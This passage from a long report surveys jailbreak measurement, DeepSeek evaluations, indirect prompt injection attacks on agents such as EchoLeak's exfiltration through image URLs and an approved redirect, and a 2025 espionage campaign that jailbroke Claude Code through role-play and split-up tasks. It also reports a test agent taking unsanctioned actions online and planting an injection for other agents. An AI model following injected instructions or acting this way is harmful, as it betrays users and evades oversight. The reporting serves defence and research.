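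Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety mechanisms. The test could not establish this because it compared finished models that differed in many ways. Meta's model also did almost as badly, though Meta was not short of money. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put little effort into refusals. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. In its post, it recommended that businesses buy separate protection for their AI systems and noted that the test resembled the method in its own product, AI Defense.

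The percentage was also easy to misread. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited Cisco's test while calling for a US ban and stated that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts. Blocking 86% would mean an attack success rate of 14%, which is lower than o1's and well outside the range SecurityWeek gave. CSIS seems to have mistaken the share of attacks that worked for the share GPT-4o blocked.

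### What an attack success rate leaves out

Cisco's result was good evidence that R1's refusals gave almost no protection against one kind of automated attack. It was much weaker evidence of how much harm R1 could do, because HarmBench's requests range from copyright violations and harassment to chemical weapons, and the success rate counts them all equally. The rate also counts an answer as a success whether or not the answer would work.

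Suppose testers give two models the same 50 requests. Forty ask for insults, song lyrics or facts found in any library, and ten ask for help with a serious crime. Model A answers all 50, so its attack success rate is 100%, but only one of its ten answers about crime would work. Model B answers 13, a rate of 26%, but four of those answers are about crime and all four would work. Model B gave four times as many working answers about crime as Model A, even though its attack success rate is about a quarter as high.

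These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that o1 was more dangerous than R1. They show why it was useful for the UK institute to check whether answers were correct. Even a correct answer may add little if the user could have found it elsewhere, and neither Cisco nor the institute measured that.

The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack has a 20% chance of working on each independent try, someone who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). A tester could report either figure for the same model. The UK institute stated how many tries it allowed, but Cisco did not say in its post how many wordings its program could test for each prompt.

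Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old one's three-year rate. They ask testers to state which requests they care about, what counts as success and how they combine repeated attempts. A precise definition can still be a bad one, such as defining unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". Most jailbreak studies treat a refusal as safe, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this assumption.

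Cisco avoided the worst of these problems by testing the models with the same prompts in one study. A reader would learn little from comparing its 100% result with the UK institute's results, because the two teams used different attacks and questions.

### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

On 4 February 2025, four days after Cisco's post, Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices. Taiwan, Italy and Texas had already taken similar steps. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) required government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from all their systems. Information Age quoted the order, in which the department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, justified the ban by citing DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand it.

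American politicians also emphasised data. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. In the summary of its report, the committee alleged that the app sent data to China and created security weaknesses for its users, and that the model covertly censored content. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology.

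The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, gave the fullest explanation. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, rated the threat to important national systems as "High". It described Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services, and said that DeepSeek stored users' conversations on servers in China. The agency listed technical faults such as outdated encryption in the phone app. It also cited a DeepSeek database that researchers had found open to the public, containing more than a million lines of records, including chat histories.

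NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models from its warning if an organisation ran them locally, with no connection to the company's servers. A Czech power company could therefore install R1 on its own computers without falling under the warning, even though the model would be just as easy to jailbreak there. The exemption suggests that Cisco's result probably had not alarmed NÚKIB. However, the agency's job is to protect information systems, so it may have considered dangerous answers outside its responsibility.

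On 1 August, seven Republican senators noted in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that R1 produced harmful content at higher rates than comparable American models (Office of Senator Young, 2025). They cited the Wall Street Journal, whose reporter had got R1 to give instructions for a bioweapon attack and to write a campaign encouraging teenage girls to harm themselves. The letter did not include Cisco's percentage.

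In four numbered requests, none of which mentioned harmful answers, the senators asked about data going to China, links with its military, harm to Americans from applications built on Chinese models, and whether developers had improperly obtained American chips or misused American models.

NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025 over national security and data protection. The jailbreaks may have added to officials' distrust, but the reasons they published were mostly about who could obtain users' data. Those reasons applied to DeepSeek's app and online services and gave little guidance to a business that wanted to download the model.

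### Jailbreaking and hijacking side by side

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, published results from testing three DeepSeek models against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency that had published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the center to study Chinese models.

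CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak technique. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection against agents. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole the user's login details.

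In its announcement, NIST gave the hijacking result only as a ratio, which could mean 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%. The jailbreak percentages also had a ratio of about 12 to 1, so DeepSeek's relative weakness was similar in the two tests. But the hijacking result was far more useful to a business choosing a model to read its email, because the business itself would be the victim. This risk remained even if the business ran the model itself, unlike the worry about servers in China.

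The announcement put performance and cost first, then hijacking, then jailbreaking. Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. It did not claim that any model was better in general, and it warned that its measurements had "methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported.

Journalists did not agree on which security result mattered more:

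- Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) opened with national security and gave the hijacking figure, but left out the jailbreak rate.
- MeriTalk led with American dominance and gave the hijacking figure before the jailbreak one.
- Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, put jailbreaking first. Her headline could have described either result.

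Two of the three outlets put an attack on the user ahead of forbidden answers, which the early coverage of DAN could not have done. Three outlets are too few to establish a trend. Axios also quoted Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The evaluation could help politicians argue for restrictions, though several governments had already restricted DeepSeek on other grounds.

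### Open-weight models in 2026

CAISI published another DeepSeek evaluation, of the V4 Pro model, on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests. This time CAISI published no jailbreak or hijacking results for DeepSeek.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published a jailbreak test ten days later. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, but complied with 98% to 100% of harmful requests when jailbreaks were used. One method, already public for an earlier DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could strengthen its own online service, but it cannot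 patch copies that people have already downloaded.

In June, it became doubtful whether the US government would keep publishing such tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and an executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who had signed the 2025 letter, asked the administration to let the center keep publishing where possible. He wrote that the center's work on DeepSeek's vulnerabilities helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

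CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, examined a model from another Chinese company that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI planted malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software developed specially, though not as long as closed American models. Those closed models are not immune either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants hijacked all 13 leading models they attacked.

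GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one could leave the attacker with a worse answer. But CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose. The model never refused these, which a test made up only of openly malicious requests would not have shown.

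CAISI warned that these results set only a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. People who run such a model themselves can alter its weights to remove its refusals, and then they need no jailbreak. The gap between 96% and 100% in Cisco's test therefore matters even less to a determined criminal.

Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. They had it attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed the task in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The assessment gave no attack success rate for forbidden questions.

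## EchoLeak and the attacks on AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that they could steal a company's private data by emailing one of its employees. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's own messages and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their Microsoft software by mid-2024. The attack closely resembled the imaginary theft of the office manager's sales figures, except that it worked on a real product.

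### What EchoLeak could steal

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and gives the model whatever looks relevant. That search could turn up an email from an outsider. Instructions in the email then led the model to put private information into the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

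Aim called this a "zero-click" attack, a term from phone hacking for an attack that works without the victim tapping on anything. The employee still had to use Copilot, so someone who never did would presumably have been safe. In the Fortune exclusive *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) relayed an explanation from Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss that Copilot scanned emails in the background. In the more technical *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) wrote that Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked about a related subject. An employee who used Copilot could not have avoided the attack by being careful, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have let the company's administrators prevent it.

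The attacker could take anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched. This was only part of what the employee could access, but the attacker could tell the model to pick out the most sensitive part.

Microsoft understood that AI security involved more than preventing rude answers, and it had anticipated attacks of this kind. It had a classifier to catch prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sources for images. The researchers got past all three. The classifier missed the email because it read like ordinary office instructions to a human colleague.

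### How bad it was

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the worldwide catalogue of software flaws and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or "Critical". The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "High".

Microsoft rated the flaw in its own product as more severe than US government analysts did, and the record in GCVE (2025), an online vulnerability database, shows why. Both agreed that an attacker could strike over a network, without an account or any help from the victim, and expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the attack crossed from one protected part of the system into another and allowed minor tampering, but the US analysts disagreed on both points.

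The entry names Copilot as the faulty product, not GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Copilot used. This fits NVIDIA's argument that the catalogue should list flaws in applications rather than models. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under the general class of injection flaws, which also includes SQL injection.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, customers did not have to install anything. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's response time was "on the (very) high side", partly because it took time to find the right teams and teach them about the problem. So some people at Microsoft knew enough about prompt injection to build defences against it, but others who had to help with the repair did not.

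Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. On 14 June, the US cyber security agency CISA recorded the level of exploitation as "none". More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still reported no known attack on a customer. But these accounts rely heavily on Microsoft, which ran the service. A victim could easily have missed the theft because, according to Reddy and Gujral, it would have looked like a broken link or image.

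Some of the claims about EchoLeak's novelty were exaggerated. Reddy and Gujral called it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working AI product, and described earlier attacks as largely theoretical. But nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer either, and Rehberger had got ChatGPT to leak a conversation in 2023. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Aim's post, Willison (2025) called it an "extended variant" of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Ravia made the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks had required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or had severely limited what the attacker could take. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how new and dangerous this one was.

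### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June, Willison (2025) explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that EchoLeak and its predecessors exploited the same weakness. An agent is open to this kind of theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and has a way to send data out.

Copilot met the first two conditions by design. It could read the employee's files, and anyone could give it text to read by emailing the employee. Microsoft had tried to prevent the third. Copilot could not send emails, and Microsoft had blocked most external links and images, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft web address that forwarded requests to other sites.

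Designers often overlook such ways for data to leak. In August 2024, Willison described one in the workplace chat service Slack, which automatically fetches a preview of any link posted. If a hijacked chatbot posted a link containing private data, fetching the preview could leak the data even if nobody clicked the link.

Willison's advice is to remove at least one of the three conditions. Vendors usually restrict the ability to send data out, because an office assistant that can't read the user's files or incoming mail is not much use. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to outside servers. This makes it harder for an attacker to collect data, but it does not prevent injections, so text on a web page could still make an answer wrong. Willison approved because ordinary software enforces the limit, and an attacker can't change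 that software's behavior with persuasive text. He also pointed out that offering the mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect users from a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said Lockdown Mode was meant for people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

The trifecta explains data theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can do harm without sending any private data to the attacker. In November 2025 Tim Kellogg proposed a broader rule: label every tool that exposes an agent to untrusted text red and every tool that can do something critical blue, then keep the agent from using both kinds at once.

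A month later, David C passed on an even simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the company's files as soon as it read the outsider's email. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but also many legitimate requests, such as comparing a supplier's offer with last year's contract. The Record noted an admission that the idea would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

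### Demonstrations and real losses

Researchers found similar flaws in one product after another. The table lists selected cases from Willison's running record, with the month he wrote about each.

| Month | Product | What the attacker could get | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Comet, Perplexity's AI browser | The user's email address and a login code from Gmail | Researchers |
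| September 2025 | Salesforce's Agentforce | Email addresses of potential customers | Researchers |
| November 2025 | Google's Antigravity, a coding tool | Code and passwords for cloud services | Researchers |
| January 2026 | Superhuman, an email program | The contents of dozens of emails | Researchers |
| March 2026 | Cline, a coding agent | The credentials for publishing new versions | A real attacker |
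| June 2026 | Meta's support chatbot | Control of other people's Instagram accounts | Real attackers |
| July 2026 | The Claude chatbot | The user's name, home city and employer | A researcher |

Browser agents are especially exposed because they read pages that anyone can write, and they do so while the user is logged in to other sites. In the Comet attack, the malicious text was in a Reddit post that the user asked the browser to summarise. The security team at Brave, which was developing a rival product, reported the flaw and later found that Perplexity's attempted fixes had not solved the problem. Willison doubted that anyone, including Brave, could build such a browser safely.

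Some of the flaws in established business software were mundane. Salesforce had restricted its agent to approved web addresses, but one of them had expired, so the researchers bought it. Superhuman treated its flaw as urgent and fixed it. Google, however, listed data theft through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that it was working on, which made reports of it ineligible for a reward. OpenAI had used a similar argument to exclude jailbreaks in 2023, but the Antigravity flaw put customers' data at risk.

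Victims may also have no way of noticing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email hijacked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to the user's Gmail account. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded anything. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in their tests. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy demonstrated an attack on Copilot for Word that copied its own instructions into each new document, as a computer worm does. Microsoft had been given 144 days to prepare but had no fix that covered the whole class of attack.

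The Cline case is the clearest example of real harm from such an attack. Cline used an AI agent to sort users' bug reports, and Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could hijack the agent and give an attacker access to the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline's software. Khan told the company, which did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version. That version only installed another AI assistant, OpenClaw, on users' computers, but the attacker could have added something far worse.

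Meta's case is harder to classify. The company had let its support chatbot change the email address linked to an Instagram account, and attackers took over well-known accounts by asking it to do so. This was a simple case of a confused deputy, in which the chatbot used Meta's authority on behalf of people who had no right to the accounts. It wasn't much of a jailbreak, and Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection either, because the attackers did not need to trick the model.

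An attacker can also be another AI agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 122 attempts, it found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and hid a prompt injection there for other coding agents to read. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

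None of these incidents was the catastrophe Willison had predicted. In a podcast released in August 2025, he predicted a major breach within six months. That September, he told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and worried that people might not take it seriously until someone did (Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*). In May 2026, he wrote about a security disaster "that we still haven't seen".

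Rehberger drew a different lesson from the lack of a disaster. In a December 2025 essay, he warned that companies could treat the absence of a successful attack on their agents as proof of security. He applied the idea of the "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan had developed in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation takes a risk, nothing happens, and it comes to treat the risk as safe. Both readings fit the record, because few people are known to have suffered losses, and nobody can say how much of this is due to good defences and how much to attackers having easier ways to steal.

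### How well agents now resist

The best early measurement comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published on 17 January 2025, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time, in a simulated office with email, files and a calendar. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The staff then worked with the UK institute to develop new attacks for this model on one set of tasks, and tested them on another set. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments.

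Repeated attempts also helped the attacker, raising the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The staff warned against relying on such averages, because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. Even rare success at stealing and deleting files would matter much more than frequent success at sending the email.

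In August 2025 Anthropic published its own test results for a browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Without specific protections, 23.6% of attacks succeeded across 123 test cases, and new protections cut this to 11.2%. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate", which is fair for a tool that could be logged in to the user's bank.

AI agents resisted attacks much better in 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and all failed.

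In August, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action before it runs and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. In a separate experiment, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous request for permission. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions.

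By the end of the month, Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code that he said worked 80% of the time, even with auto mode on. It led the agent to download files and run code that loaded one of them without the agent detecting it. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. A reader objected that this was not really prompt injection, since the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker, and Willison agreed. The attack therefore does not contradict the score of zero in 720, but it would compromise the user's computer just as badly, and no one could have predicted it from a test based on 72 known scenarios.

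Models have become much harder to hijack with familiar methods. The evidence of progress is weaker against the best attack anyone can find, which matters more to people who have to decide what an agent may do unsupervised. Irarrázaval's volunteers and Anthropic's contractor all failed, but one experienced specialist succeeded within weeks of auto mode becoming the default. Willison and Rehberger both still recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a hijacked agent can reach little of value.

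### When officials paid attention

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about such attacks as early as 30 August 2023, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* by David C. He first described a hostile user manipulating a company's chatbot into making upsetting or embarrassing statements, which then appeared on social media. He called this "only a small reputational risk" and then asked readers to imagine a bank with an AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks the assistant about this month's spending, it reads the instructions and sends the attacker money.

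This is useful evidence of how an official understood the early demonstrations. David C used a familiar story about embarrassing text to introduce a danger most readers had never heard of, and said which was more serious. A companion NCSC post was less clear, because it defined prompt injection as something a user does and grouped offensive content and leaks of confidential information together.

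The table lists the main official steps on indirect prompt injection and the time from Greshake and colleagues' February 2023 paper to each step.

| Date | Country | Step | Months since February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | UK | Warned businesses with the bank example | 6 |
| By January 2024 | US | Gave indirect prompt injection its own section in a taxonomy of attacks | 11 |
| January 2025 | US | Published tests of agent hijacking | 23 |
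| September 2025 | US | Compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on hijacking | 31 |
| December 2025 | UK | Warned that the problem may never be fully fixed | 34 |
| January 2026 | US | Asked the public for information on agent security | 35 |
| July 2026 | US | Published hijacking results for GLM-5.2 | 41 |

By December 2025, David C was much more worried. He thought the name "prompt injection" misled many security professionals into expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of data leaks to change their habits. He feared a similar wave of breaches as companies added AI to most of their applications. He advised companies that could not tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the task.

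In the United States a month later, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), dated 8 January, asked developers, businesses and security researchers how to protect systems that act on the outside world. It listed indirect prompt injection as an example of the risks, alongside models with deliberately planted backdoors and models that cause harm without any attacker. CAISI said it did not want general comments about chatbots or about people misusing agents for cyberattacks. Official interest had changed considerably since the 2023 DEF CON contest, which tested only what people could get a chatbot to say.

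CAISI's stated reasons were largely economic. It said insecure agents could slow adoption and so hold back American competitiveness, though it also mentioned possible future threats to infrastructure and public safety. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. None of the official steps in the table was a binding rule.

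### How much of the delay was a lack of agents

The British warning took only six months, when DAN and Sydney were still fresh and most businesses were only considering products built on language models. The fame of jailbreaks evidently did not stop at least one government agency from seeing the other danger. The first American hijacking tests took longer, coming 17 months after that warning.

For part of that time there was little to test, because a hijacking test needs an agent that can use tools reliably. The Americans used a model released in October 2024 and a testing framework from ETH Zurich. But UK AISI was already measuring what agents could do in May 2024, nine months after the NCSC's warning. By the end of August 2024, according to the list in Willison's trifecta post, researchers had demonstrated data theft in ten products, including ChatGPT, Slack and a version of Microsoft's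 Copilot. Fortune (2024) reported from the Black Hat security conference that month on vulnerabilities in Microsoft's AI products.

A shortage of agents can therefore explain roughly the first nine months of the gap. It explains the other eight less well, although good tests take time to build and the institutes had limited staff.

Low use of agents probably explains more of the delay in wider attention, since few people worry about attacks on products they do not use. When EchoLeak became public, Gruss told Goldman that most organisations had not yet widely adopted agents and were "just experimenting". FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* linked the January 2026 request to growing commercial interest in agents.

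But low use was also partly a result of the attacks. Gruss said large companies were afraid to use agents because of such flaws, though he was selling a remedy and may have overstated their fear. According to the America First Policy Institute, CAISI similarly stated that concerns about agent security in US federal agencies "hinder adoption today". If security fears kept organisations from adopting agents, some people had understood the danger well before officials began publishing tests.

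### How the press described it

Coverage of EchoLeak was very different from coverage of DAN. Goldman described a flaw that let hackers steal emails, spreadsheets and chats, and never used the word "jailbreak". The trade press also treated it as theft. Cybersecurity Dive called it a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek ran the headline *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The full headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* included "Corporate Data Theft". A year earlier, the same magazine had reported that chatbots were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

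Aim made EchoLeak easy to report by giving journalists a victim, a catchy name and a comparison with phone hacking. Microsoft supplied a CVE number and a severity score. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had given reporters a list of objectionable answers, and most wrote about those. In both cases, reporters focused on what the researchers had chosen to demonstrate.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* correctly reported that there had been no data breach, but its headline suggested that a different setting would have protected users. Ravia had found no evidence for this.

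The old confusion between jailbreaking and prompt injection survived in more specialised writing. Reddy and Gujral's academic study of an attack by an outsider gave the DAN jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. In his post on the trifecta, Willison repeated his complaint that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection.

When programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed the attack on Comet in August 2025, almost all of them understood how serious it was and why the proposed fixes would probably fail. Willison, who was used to seeing people underestimate the problem, wrote that "the tide is finally turning". Two days later, he quoted Schneier, who had applied the term "prompt injection" to ordinary jailbreaks in 2023 but was now writing about agents that encounter hostile text while they work: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

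## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers were directing Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. These attackers were the tool's own users, whereas the EchoLeak attack let an outsider turn an AI assistant against the person using it.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November in a short summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a longer report with the same title. It said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the group succeeded in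 "a handful" of cases but did not name the targets. China rejected the accusation, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

According to Anthropic's full report, a human operator chose a target, and the group's own software then assigned tasks to many copies of Claude. These copies examined the target's network, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The humans decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a human spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

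Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the humans had to check everything it reported.

Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It first wrote in its summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

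### A jailbreak without a forbidden answer

The attackers got Claude to do the work by misrepresenting its purpose and dividing it into small tasks that looked harmless. This was a jailbreak in the same sense as the DAN prompts of 2022 and 2023.

But the campaign produced very little that anyone would have posted as a screenshot. A company's own security staff scan networks and test passwords every day. In the campaign, these actions were harmful because the networks belonged to other people and, if Anthropic identified the group correctly, the results went to a spy agency's hackers. Someone reading Claude's replies one at a time could have found many of them acceptable. The full report says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so Anthropic caught the group through a pattern of activity. An attack success rate based on a list of forbidden questions would have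 revealed little about this danger.

Unlike most early jailbreaks, the campaign also had victims. The attackers took data from organisations that had no part in the conversation with Claude.

In March 2024, Willison said he knew of no jailbreak that had enabled someone to commit a crime they couldn't have committed without it. The campaign may not be an exception. Anthropic thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people. A government can hire ten hackers, so for this group the jailbreak mainly saved labour. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks, but this campaign doesn't show that, because the group behind it was well funded.

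### Headlines about automation and China

Anthropic gave journalists two ways to describe the deception. It said outright in the summary that the attackers had jailbroken Claude, but in the full report it referred instead to role-play and "social engineering", the usual term for tricking an employee into helping a hacker.

Most headlines left out the deception and focused on the automation or on China. The BBC's was *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, although the story itself explained that hackers had tricked the chatbot. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) stressed that the hackers were Chinese and the AI was American. Fortune (2025) called the AI's 80% to 90% share of the work the most notable part of the disclosure. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven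 Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025) presented the extent of the automation as the new worry. Business Today (2025), an Indian magazine, did put the jailbreak in its headline.

In February 2023, reporters described jailbreaks by what the chatbot would say. That framing had little influence on coverage of the 2025 campaign, in which a jailbreak led to real break-ins. Most headlines did not mention the jailbreak, so people who read only the headlines would not have learned that the attackers had used the same basic trick as the makers of DAN. Anthropic encouraged this omission by putting "AI-orchestrated" in the title of its report, though the suspected involvement of a foreign government would have made a strong story anyway.

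### What Congress wanted to know

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter warned that AI agents could act as an "operational force multiplier" for foreign hackers and repeated Anthropic's claim that the attack had run largely without human intervention. The letter did not use the word "jailbreak". The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was more cautious, calling the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that this would be an Anthropic executive's first appearance before Congress about the campaign.

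Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to the hearing on 17 December. The hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains the word "jailbroke" once, in quotation marks, in Graham's written statement. In his spoken statement, he said the attackers had "deceived the model".

Members were more interested in China. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. Two Democrats, Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner, criticised the decision, and Magaziner cited the campaign as an argument against it. He called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack by China "against our country". Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, also described it as a deliberate attack on the United States. In a written statement, Graham said the targets belonged to "foreign governments and global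 companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not described the United States as the main target.

One exchange suggests that people could easily misunderstand a jailbreak. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether the attackers might still be "sleeping inside the program" and watching Anthropic fix the problem. Graham repeated the point from his opening statement that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic. The attackers were customers with accounts and had no need to break into the company.

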